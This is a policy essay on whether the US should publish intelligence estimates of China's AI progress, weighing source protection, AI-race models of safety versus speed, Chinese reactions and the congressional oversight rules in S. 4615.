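Once a rival knows what analysts measure, it can try to manipulate those measurements. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviets reportedly flew the same few bombers past Western observers more than once, which contributed to American fears of a "bomber gap". Similarly, if analysts treat steady heat as a sign of training, a government could fake a training site by filling a building with electric heaters. Running 400 megawatts of heaters for 30 days would use 288 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $17 million at six cents per kilowatt-hour. If analysts were checking for sites above a 100-megawatt limit, as in the earlier example of an AI agreement, a rival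 could hide a 400-megawatt project by splitting it among five sites of 80 megawatts.

A laboratory can understate its models' abilities more easily than it can overstate them. It can raise a model's scores by training on published test questions, but this will not help the model much on problems it has never seen. To look weaker, the laboratory only has to keep its best model private or publish a version with some skills removed. Foreign testers might recover those skills with extra training, but they cannot test a model they do not have. So a government that bases its public estimate on released models gives a rival an easy way to appear further behind than it is.

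### Partners, colleagues and credibility

Some of the best information on a rival's AI would come from other governments. A country that makes chip-making machines might learn from the engineers who repair them how many chips a rival's factory produces. If Washington published the figure, the engineers could lose access to the factory, and their government might share less next time. In May 2017, British police stopped sharing information about the Manchester bombing investigation with the United States after *The New York Times* published leaked photographs of evidence. They resumed within about a day. A leak about terrorism is an imperfect guide to a deliberate release about AI, but it suggests that partners do retaliate and that a close ally may not do so for long.

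Companies could also become less willing to share information. A cloud provider that notices copying attempts may hesitate to report them if its customers' activity might appear in a press release.

Agencies may also share less within their own government. Harrington warns that if officials release intelligence without properly consulting the agencies, the agencies will keep informing the president but may cut off the mid-level officials who do most of the policy work. Something like this happened after the Libyan disclosures. The NSA put its terrorism reports into a new restricted category and at first delivered them only on paper to a short list of people. State Department and White House staff complained that this was too slow, and the agency had to relax the rules.

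Mistakes also reduce the trust a government will need for its next warning, as those in the Iraq white paper did. Published AI forecasts would often give critics mistakes to point to. If a government publishes ten independent forecasts, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, even if the analysts have done their job perfectly. A miss is likely to get more attention than the successes. Harrington thinks politicians may then blame the agencies, and says governments need a better way to share responsibility when they publish intelligence.

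### How to publish at a lower cost

Officials can often replace a classified image with a commercial one, which can also help persuade people, as Jones notes of the 2022 releases. But an image of a roof will not show which laboratory is working inside, and officials still have to consider whether an outsider could plausibly have found the site.

Tests of public models, such as CAISI's, put no spies at risk, but they cover only what a laboratory has chosen to release. Testers also have to keep some questions private, so readers have to trust the results for those questions.

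For the remaining subjects, officials can publish ranges instead of exact figures. A report that Laboratory X has cut its compute needs by "a third to a half" would defeat the trap with 12 different figures, because all 12 fall within that range. But readers can sometimes combine ranges to get a narrower one. If one report says that a laboratory has 50,000 to 100,000 chips and the next says 80,000 to 150,000, a reader who knows the stock has not changed can narrow it to between 80,000 and 100,000. A range is also less useful than an exact estimate. If the largest training runs double in size every six months, a twofold range in a laboratory's chips corresponds to about six months of progress, nearly as much as the whole lag that CAISI found for V4.

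Waiting can reduce how much an announcement gives away. American agencies had known for years about the secret enrichment plant that Iran was building near Qom before President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France exposed it in September 2009. Iran had realised that its secret was out and had told international inspectors about the plant a few days earlier, so the announcement revealed less than it would have before. William Burns, as CIA director, recommended publishing only rarely. He expected public releases to continue after 2022 if governments "make it the exception, not the rule". The proposals for regular reports on Chinese AI would make publication the rule, so those reports would have to rely mainly on commercial pictures, public models and other material that exposes nobody.

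Delaying publication works poorly for AI because the information loses value faster than the danger to the source fades. The 12 researchers who knew about Laboratory X's training method in March will probably still work there in September, and the security staff can still list them as suspects. By the time the spy has left the laboratory, the method may be widely known.

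## Would publication slow an AI race or speed it up?

Publishing an assessment could do harm even if it exposed no sources, because laboratories might speed up after reading it. It could also do good if they had been rushing needlessly. Simple mathematical models of races to develop a dangerous technology help show when knowing a rival's position makes a race safer.

### A race in which safety costs time

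Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, then chooses its safety effort, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety effort is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

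A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

To put the model in months, suppose that taking every precaution would delay a developer by ten months. Developers A and B each have a head start of 0 to 20 months over the weakest possible competitor, with every length equally likely. Enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues work out what each developer does in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own plan.

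If neither A nor B knows anyone's head start, including its own, both take every precaution. A would raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 55 percent by skipping a month of safety work. But that would also add a 10 percent chance of disaster if A won, and this risk slightly outweighs the gain.

If each developer knows only its own head start, one with a longer head start can do more safety work. In this example, the share of the safety work that a developer does is its head start divided by 20 months, so it does 80 percent with a 16-month head start and 20 percent with a 4-month one.

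If both developers know both head starts, A's choice depends on its lead. Suppose A leads by Δ, measured as a fraction of the ten months, and does a share s of the safety work. B can finish first only by doing less than s − Δ. B's expected payoff would then be just under s − Δ, the chance that its AI would work. Letting A win would give B (1 − e)s. So B stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e. A wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it sets s at Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

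Suppose A has a head start of 16 months and B has 15. While each knows only its own figure, A does 80 percent of the safety work and B does 75 percent. A wins, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. If both figures are then published, B sees that it will lose by half a month and that it could get just ahead by cutting its safety work to 69 percent. A would respond by cutting to 78 percent. The cuts continue until B is doing almost no safety work and A is doing 10 percent, which is its one-month lead divided by the ten months that full safety work takes. Publication has raised the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 90 percent.

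| A's head start | B's head start | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 15 months | 20% | 90% |
| 16 months | 6 months | 20% | 0% |
| 8 months | 2 months | 60% | 40% |

Publication helps if A's lead turns out to be long enough, and it hurts if A and its rival are close. Averaged over every possible pair of head starts, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 33 percent chance of disaster if each developer knows only its own position and 42 percent if both know everything. Knowing more can make the race safer when the rivals dislike each other less. With an enmity of 0.5 and head starts of no more than ten months, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each knows only its own position and 42 percent if both know everything.

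### When luck matters more than a small lead

A weaker laboratory sometimes makes a discovery first, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to their model through a number m, called decisiveness. If a developer's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)). In the example, a one-month advantage is a d of 0.1, which gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 88 percent if m is 20.

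In one model of an AI race, revealing developers' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending mainly on decisiveness (m), which is how much a little extra speed improves the odds of winning. In a simulated race with an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public was more dangerous than keeping them private when m was above about 6, and safer when it was below. Two developers who know they are close will cut corners only if a little extra speed is likely to win the race. If luck matters more, cutting corners brings a large risk of disaster for only slightly better odds, so both become careful. Developers who know only their own capability become careful more slowly as decisiveness falls, and the weak ones keep gambling because they suspect they are behind.

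Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme he had not treated as urgent. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no such race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think the Soviet Union could have prevented the American missile build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. This is their weakest example, because the United States kept building missiles after learning the truth in 1961. The atomic bomb is a similar case. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, but the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight.

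Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as developers grow surer of how to finish it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they spent far more to build it quickly. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that many now expect it within a decade. If developers are also surer of how to build it, the race is probably more decisive than it looked in 2023, and publishing a small lead is more dangerous.

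An actual release would contain one government's estimate, which might be wrong or chosen for effect, rather than the perfect knowledge assumed in both models. American companies would learn more about their competitors from it than Chinese companies would, because Chinese engineers can already use the American AI models on sale. Chinese laboratories would mainly learn how much the United States knows about them.

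In the models, the leader's safety also depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so American companies may be watching the wrong competitor. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, describes a frontier dominated by two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If each is mainly afraid of the other, news that China is eight months behind would not slow either of them. China's position would start to matter if the American companies agreed to slow down together.

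### Spending the lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such an agreement in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He would start with independent evaluators inside the companies, then have laboratories in democracies coordinate, and finally seek agreement among governments, including China's. He thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

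In the model's terms, Amodei describes a leader with maximum enmity (e = 1), which can spend exactly its lead on safety. When e is 0.5, A can spend twice its lead, because B would rather see A succeed safely than win by a reckless gamble. So Amodei's limit is as tight as he says only if a Chinese victory would be about as bad as a disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it.

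A country can also use up its lead only once. If American laboratories worked at half speed and Chinese ones at full speed, an eight-month American lead would last 16 months. It would last longer if Chinese progress depended on copying American models, because slower American progress would leave less to copy.

Suppose again that taking every precaution costs ten months, and compare a lead of 12 months with a lead of two:

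| Lead | If the government keeps it secret | If the government publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Companies may skip precautions they have time for | Companies can take every precaution and stay ahead |
| 2 months | Companies may slow down too much and fall behind without noticing | Companies have time for few precautions, and both sides have a reason to skip those |

If intelligence shows that a country has a long lead over its rival, keeping that secret wastes the chance to slow down. Officials could brief the companies in private, but senators and newspapers would keep demanding speed, and officials could not show them the evidence that the rival is far behind.

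Amodei thinks the United States is ahead of China, and publishing evidence of a long lead would, as he hopes, give companies and their regulators a reason to take more care. But it could also have the opposite effect. According to the *Business Standard* article *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposed slowing down because the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead.

The country that is behind may also respond in different ways. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise earlier work by Stafford and others as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A government that dreads losing and cannot win safely may prefer to use a risky technology.

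The case for secrecy is strongest when the lead is short. If neither side knows how close the other is, both may take more care. But American companies that slowed down by ten months on a two-month lead would finish eight months behind. Amodei would regard this as a catastrophe, whereas someone who worries mostly about accidents might find it acceptable. Publishing a two-month lead would prevent the mistake but might start the race to the bottom in the example of A and B. It could also give both governments a good reason to negotiate, by showing that either would risk losing the race if it were careful alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, information can let countries make their own restraint depend on what the other side does.

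A government might therefore want to publish long leads and hide short ones. This would stop working once people knew the policy, because they would take silence to mean that the lead was short, just as car buyers distrust a seller who won't show the inspection report.

So the government would have to decide whether to publish before it knew how long A's lead was. In the example, publication removes a 20 percent chance of disaster if A leads by ten months and adds 70 percentage points if A leads by one. If these were the only possibilities, a government that cared only about avoiding disaster should commit to publishing only if it thought there was at least a 78 percent chance that the lead was long. These numbers are invented, but in any decisive race, learning that the lead is short raises the risk more than learning that it is long lowers it. Private analysts already publish estimates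 of the lag that range from four to nine months, so a release would change behaviour only if it moved people away from that range.

A government that wanted to encourage caution could publish its estimate of each country's total computing power instead of the American lead in months. This would usually expose fewer sources than publishing the date of a training run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that it probably has room to slow down. (The 80,000 Hours estimate was 16 times.) As AI gets better at research, extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so an American pause would be easier to reverse. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies could not.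 If five American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much computing power as all of China. This argument depends more heavily on export controls than one based on a lead in months, because a lead in chips shrinks if the controls fail.

### Would a reassuring number reassure anyone?

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that numbers will persuade Washington. In her ChinaTalk essay, she writes that the fear of losing to China is more a psychological problem than a question of capability, and that anxious people notice the evidence that confirms their fear.

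She calls the advantages that such people see in China the "but China" bundle, and examines each. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power is little use to an AI laboratory without advanced chips. People also say that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. A third claim is that China has more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of text on the web, and laboratories increasingly rely on specialised training data, which Chinese companies still buy from abroad.

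Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. If people's fear of rivals does not depend on the size of the lead, no lead will ever be large enough to reassure them, and they would explain away a declassified estimate too.

A good reply is that Washington has not yet had an official estimate to consider. The lag figures come from research groups, companies and CAISI's tests of released models, and none of them can rule out the suspicion that China is hiding its best work. A joint judgment by the intelligence agencies could at least address that suspicion, since the agencies may know something about unreleased models. If they said with high confidence that no Chinese laboratory had a secret model close to the American frontier, a senator who still believed in one would have to explain why.

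Publishing evidence that a rival is behind may not slow the race. Agencies can rarely prove that something doesn't exist, and in 1960 the Air Force treated missing evidence of Soviet missiles as a failure to look hard enough. An official report would also contain some alarming sentences, which anxious readers would quote. And some people would want speed whatever the estimate showed. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and if that is true, a long lead is no reason to relax before the race is over.

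The two explanations imply different outcomes. If Washington lacks good information, a reassuring estimate should persuade at least some lawmakers to support slower development. If Qian is right, they will accept the estimate but say that the lead must be wider still. Until somebody publishes such an estimate, the evidence slightly favours her explanation, because people in Washington could not tell her what lead would be enough, a question they could have answered without secret intelligence.

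### How a release looks from Beijing

If the United States announced that a Chinese laboratory was eight months behind and short of chips, Chinese officials could take this as a boast. They might ignore it, or they might feel humiliated and give the laboratory more money. Khrushchev may have reacted similarly to the Gilpatric speech by looking for a quick remedy.

Chinese leaders could also take a report that China is behind as a threat. American export controls are partly responsible for China's chip shortage, so such a report from Washington also shows that the controls are working and that the US has a reason to keep them. The larger the published lead, the stronger the case in Beijing for spending heavily on Chinese chips. An American claim to be on the verge of a decisive advantage would be more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war to stop a rival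 from gaining one. They think a war over AI is unlikely for now, partly because both countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but that it would become more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Chinese officials could also take the announcement as proof of spying, especially if it included something that only the laboratory's staff knew. They would then tighten security, and might order laboratories to stop releasing their best models. Outsiders learn most of what they know about Chinese AI by testing open-weight models, so without those releases the next American estimate would have to rely more on secret sources. It would then be harder for outsiders to check and would look even more like the product of spying.

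Chinese reactions so far have depended on what Americans were saying. The Foreign Ministry rejected the accusations of copying, but the state newspaper *China Daily* repeated the American finding that the gap had narrowed to 3 percent. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, describing Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance and protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Alberto also says that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", but a secondhand remark in a newsletter is weak evidence.

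These responses suggest that China's newspapers would welcome as good publicity an official American estimate that China is only slightly behind. If the estimate showed a long lag and came with a proposal to slow down together, they would probably treat it as a trick to keep China behind. Amodei's argument makes that suspicion easier to hold, because he wants democracies to make their lead as large as possible and then invite China to coordinate. None of this shows how Chinese leaders would react in private.

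### Is China racing at all?

An estimate of what a rival intends could affect a race more than an estimate of how far behind it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists four assumptions behind the view that the United States should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One is that somebody else is racing or is likely to. If intelligence agencies had good evidence on that point, publishing it would directly strengthen or weaken the case for racing.

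Beliefs about a rival's plans can cancel out the fear of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because they fear coming second. In an invented example, two countries can each deploy a dangerous AI or wait. Deploying first gains a country 10, and coming second loses it 10. If anyone deploys, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 100, an expected loss of 20. A country that expects its rival to deploy faces that expected loss either way, so it does better by deploying first.

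If China is certain to deploy, the United States faces the expected loss of 20 whatever it does. If it waits, it also loses 10 for coming second, so it should deploy and take an even chance of being first. This holds even if the disaster is ten times worse, because the United States cannot avoid the risk by waiting. If China is certain to wait, deploying is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and waiting is worth 0, so the United States should wait.

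If the United States is unsure whether China will deploy, it should deploy when it thinks the chance is above 50 percent. If the disaster would be ten times worse, the threshold rises to 95 percent. Fear of disaster therefore restrains a country only while it doubts that its rival will deploy. Publishing an estimate that China is racing could remove that doubt, while publishing an estimate that it isn't could preserve it.

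Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of China being in such a race came almost entirely from American companies and commentators. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it loosened its controls on chip exports to China. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

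They are careful to say that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". Public evidence cannot show what Xi has decided in private, and they cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Secret intelligence could add most here, but very few people would know about such a decision, so publishing intelligence about it would put them at great risk. A leader can also change his mind within a week of the estimate, partly because of it.

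Racing would also make the intelligence worse. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. AI capability already "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so each country could misjudge the balance of power and both could enter a crisis expecting to win. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance can make a race safer, but they concede in a footnote that secrecy can also prevent the trust an agreement needs.

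Governments can share other information that does less to provoke a race. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for keeping AI under control in the same way, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States could publish such a method without revealing how far behind China is.

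## Who decides what is released, and which rules would keep releases honest?

Someone in government has to decide whether to publish a safety method, a reassuring estimate or an alarming one. Under Executive Order 13526, the US Director of National Intelligence can declassify intelligence from any of the agencies. On 4 October 2026, President Trump also put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which must ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

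### One official with two jobs

Suppose the agencies conclude that the best Chinese laboratory is a year behind and short of chips. Publishing this would help people who want to regulate American companies or slow them down. If the agencies conclude that the laboratory is only two months behind, publishing that would help people who want American companies to move faster. Clayton could favour one side without lying. For example, he could withhold the first finding because he judges the sources too sensitive, and publish the second because he judges that the public interest outweighs the risk. Since the order does not define the public interest, nobody could easily show that he was wrong.

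He has made his own view fairly clear, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). Other members have interests that could conflict, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026) and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Bessent has led trade talks with Beijing and might prefer a calm estimate in the week of a summit. Hegseth has a budget to defend and might prefer a more alarming one.

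None of this shows that Clayton has slanted anything. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the task force was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. An official who knows both the secrets and the policy questions may also know better which secrets would be useful to the public. But a conflict of interest damages trust even when the official is honest. In the 1980s William Casey ran the CIA while arguing for his own foreign policies in President Reagan's cabinet. Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress in 1987 that he had come to doubt the objectivity of the intelligence he received, and urged that intelligence gathering be separated from policymaking. Newspaper readers will be no better than Shultz, who had a security clearance, at telling where the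 analysis ends.

The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, which puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Press accounts list its topics as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. They don't mention an assessment of rival countries, though it would be hard to discuss the American lead without one. Trump did not promise to publish the report when he announced the task force, and no official appears to have promised to since.

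In August the White House told a few technology companies that it would hold a public event to promote its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models but would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). If it treats the task force's report the same way, officials will describe conclusions that the public cannot read.

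The wording of releases could also mislead. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, including reports. In the order, the term refers to AI in general, not to superintelligence as researchers use the word. An official statement such as "China's super intelligence is six months behind ours" could be accurate about chatbots but alarm a reader who knows the researchers' meaning.

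### What the Senate's bill would require

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wants more oversight of releases. Section 307 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would add notice requirements to the two provisions that let officials release intelligence they would normally protect. When the director declassifies or downgrades material about sources, methods or activities under section 3.1(c) of the executive order, he would have to notify the congressional intelligence committees and the Archivist, who keeps federal records, immediately and in writing. When an agency declassifies something under section 3.1(d) because the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy, it would have to notify the same recipients and two other committees. Each notice would include a copy of the released information.

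The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives as its reason that it has "historically not received timely notice" of such decisions. Its report also directs the agencies, separately from the bill, to start sending notices. Committee reports lack the force of law, but agencies rarely ignore the committees that authorise their budgets.

Section 307 would leave large gaps. Legislators would receive the notice when officials release the information, too late to object. They would get a copy of the released material but not of what officials held back. The section also covers only those two provisions, so the president could still declassify information himself without giving notice. It would not have required notice in 2003, when Bush authorised Libby to discuss the Iraq estimate with a reporter. Nor would it cover reports that analysts write for the public from the start, such as the Annual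 Threat Assessment.

Section 603 would put into law the rules for analysis that are now set by a directive from the director's office. Analysts would have to describe the quality of their sources, explain likelihood and confidence, separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations and point out significant disagreements between agencies. They could not shape a product to promote a policy. Most products would need a section explaining how the analysts met the main standards, though products under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would not. Once the rules were law, a director could no longer weaken them without Congress.

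Section 603 applies only to products that intelligence agencies publish using several kinds of intelligence. The CIA's white paper on Iraq would probably have qualified, but a speech, a White House post about Moonshot or the task force's own report would not. Disagreements must be reported to "customers", meaning the officials who read the product, but the bill does not require agencies to keep dissents in a public version. The director and the agency heads would decide how to measure compliance, so Clayton would help judge whether analysts had kept policy out of their work while he was running a policy campaign himself.

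The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026. No senator objected to section 307 or section 603 in the additional or minority views. Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, voted no mainly because the chairman would not allow a debate on certain classified activities. Jon Ossoff, the third opponent, added no explanation.

Wyden also objected that the bill would let the intelligence director and the CIA director choose their own chief lawyers without Senate confirmation. Those lawyers would advise on whether a disclosure was lawful, and in 2003 a lawyer's advice persuaded Libby to talk. Wyden also complained that the committee had rejected his whistleblower protections by nine votes to eight. An analyst might need those protections to tell Congress that a public summary had left out her agency's dissent. Wyden did welcome a clause that stops the directors from blocking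 whistleblower complaints by withholding security instructions.

The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since May but does not appear to have had a vote there. The House intelligence committee has approved its own version. In recent years Congress has usually passed the intelligence bill as part of the annual defence bill, but in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain, with disputes over spending and Iran still unsettled. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. If the current Congress ends without passing S. 4615, the bill lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it. Its main authors were the Republican chairman and the Democratic vice chairman, so the two sections could easily return.

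### Making the public text match the secret one

A fixed publication date would stop officials from choosing a convenient moment to release a figure, which notice to Congress does little to prevent. Suppose China's measured lag falls to four months whenever one of its laboratories releases a strong model, then grows by a month every month until the next release half a year later. Officials who can choose the date can wait to publish a figure near four months or near ten, and either will be true. If they must publish on the first day of each quarter, they have to report the lag measured at that time.

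Intelligence agencies can publish information on a schedule, as they do with their budget total. They published the total voluntarily for 1997 and 1998, then stopped. Congress made publication compulsory in 2007, and the director of national intelligence must now disclose the total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, under U.S. Code's *Miscellaneous Intelligence Community Authorities*. The office has published the number whether it rose or fell, most recently $78.1 billion for 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. But a budget total is a single sum, whereas an agency required to publish a quarterly estimate of a rival's AI could meet its deadline with a phrase as vague as "most capable competitor".

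Publishing on a schedule can also expose intelligence sources. If the agencies estimate in one edition that Laboratory X has 50,000 to 150,000 chips and in the next that it has 95,000 to 105,000, the laboratory's security staff will infer that somebody gained access to its information in the past three months. The agencies could protect the source by continuing to publish the wider range, but this would slightly mislead readers.

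The law would have to specify what goes in the report and who gets it. The Senate committee did this for a report on foreign cyber criminals. The agencies must write it in unclassified form, discuss what they have failed to collect, and make it public. For the analysis due before the Commerce Department licenses AI exports, the committee asked for an unclassified text with an optional classified annex but did not require publication, even though that text could affect a much bigger debate.

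Publishing dissents would help with what a schedule leaves out. For the hypothetical Laboratory X, a useful dissent might read, "The Department of Energy thinks this unlikely, because it doubts that the laboratory has enough working chips. Proof of a second data centre would change its view." Readers would learn who disagrees, how much and why. Naming the agency matters because readers who saw only "most analysts" could not tell that the government's centrifuge experts had rejected a claim about centrifuges.

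But naming the dissenting agency can reveal how the intelligence was collected. If only the NSA disagrees with a confident judgment, the rival may suspect an intercepted call. Agencies can also dissent out of self-interest, as the Air Force's critics suspected in the missile-gap years, and a politician can quote the dissent as if it were the main finding. Readers would still be better off seeing a self-interested dissent than not knowing that the agencies disagreed.

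Someone who has read the secret text can check whether the public one is fair. This worked briefly in October 2002, when Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee and had read the secret Iraq estimate, pressed the CIA to release more of it. On 7 October, days before the vote on the war, the CIA sent him a letter it had cleared for publication. The letter included a judgment missing from the public white paper, that the threat of an invasion would make Saddam more likely to attack the United States. Congress still authorised the war, and reportedly only a handful of senators had read the whole estimate.

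American securities law already applies a comparable test to companies. They can keep many facts private, but when they speak, they may not omit facts that investors need to avoid being misled. Clayton enforced that rule as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. Investors who lose money can sue over a half-truth, but nobody could sue over a misleading summary of a secret estimate, because a court would struggle to establish what had been left out. The closest substitute for such lawsuits is oversight by legislators.

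The congressional intelligence committees are a weak check on releases because their majorities often belong to the president's party. In May the Republican majority voted nine to eight to block Senator Wyden's appeal for a vote on his two classified amendments. A majority could also decline to examine a misleading release. Congress could let the senior committee member from each party attach a short statement saying whether the public version fairly summarizes the classified one. Agencies could remove details from these statements only to protect sources. If the two statements contradicted each other, readers would still know to be careful.

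An official could still get round each of these rules:

| Way to mislead | Rule that helps most | How an official could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped caveats | Likelihood and confidence printed beside each judgment | Make the claim in a speech instead |
| Omitted dissent | Dissents that name the agency | Agree on wording too vague to dissent from |
| Narrow definition | The same definitions in every edition | Choose a convenient one for the first edition |
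| Timing | Fixed dates | Brief a reporter between editions |
| Choice of excerpt | Legislators who see both texts | Quote a report they have not seen |

### Checking whether the secret text is right

Even a faithful summary of the Iraq estimate would have been wrong about the weapons, because the estimate itself was wrong. Scoring old forecasts is the easiest way to find out how often an agency makes mistakes. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, so the method rewards analysts for expressing the right amount of doubt. An analyst who gives ten events a 70 percent chance, of which seven happen, scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. One who declares all ten certain scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by someone who says 50 percent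 every time.

Intelligence forecasts can be checked against what later happened. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study that did this for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and, if anything, hedged more than they needed to. Those forecasts were written for officials, not the public, so the result does not show that published forecasts would be as honest.

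AI suits scoring better than most subjects because many forecasts can be settled within months. If the agencies say that Laboratory X will probably release a model by September that passes a named test, everyone will know in September whether it did. But there would be few forecasts, so a good score could be luck. Someone guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would get at least four out of five right 19 percent of the time, and at least 14 out of 20 about 6 percent of the time. An agency that published five forecasts a year would take several years to earn much trust. Officials could also publish only the forecasts they were surest of, so the score should include the secret ones too, and the committees should check the calculation. Section 603 would not produce such a score, since it requires agency heads to measure how well analysts follow the standards, not how often they are right.

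A separate testing body reduces the need for trust because outsiders can repeat some of its work. Government testing is also a check on the companies, which have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", according to an expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*. But CAISI belongs to the department that runs export controls and promotes American business. The intelligence agencies have sought a bigger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. They could compare secret evidence with test results, but a public tester that joined them would lose much of its credibility.

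A better model may be a statistical agency, which announces its publication dates long in advance and follows published methods. Even that model has limits, since Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after it reported weak job growth. A fixed term for the director would help a little. Starting in 2029, S. 4615 would give the head of the Energy Department's intelligence office a six-year term and require Senate confirmation, but it does not limit the president's power to dismiss that person.

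Allies can review American assessments with an independence that no American agency has. The Netherlands and Japan make chip-making machines and lose sales when Washington restricts exports to China. If Dutch analysts agreed that a Chinese factory was close to a breakthrough that justified tighter controls, their agreement would be more persuasive than another American agency's, because the controls would cost their country money. A joint assessment takes longer, though, and each partner can insist on removing anything that might expose its sources.

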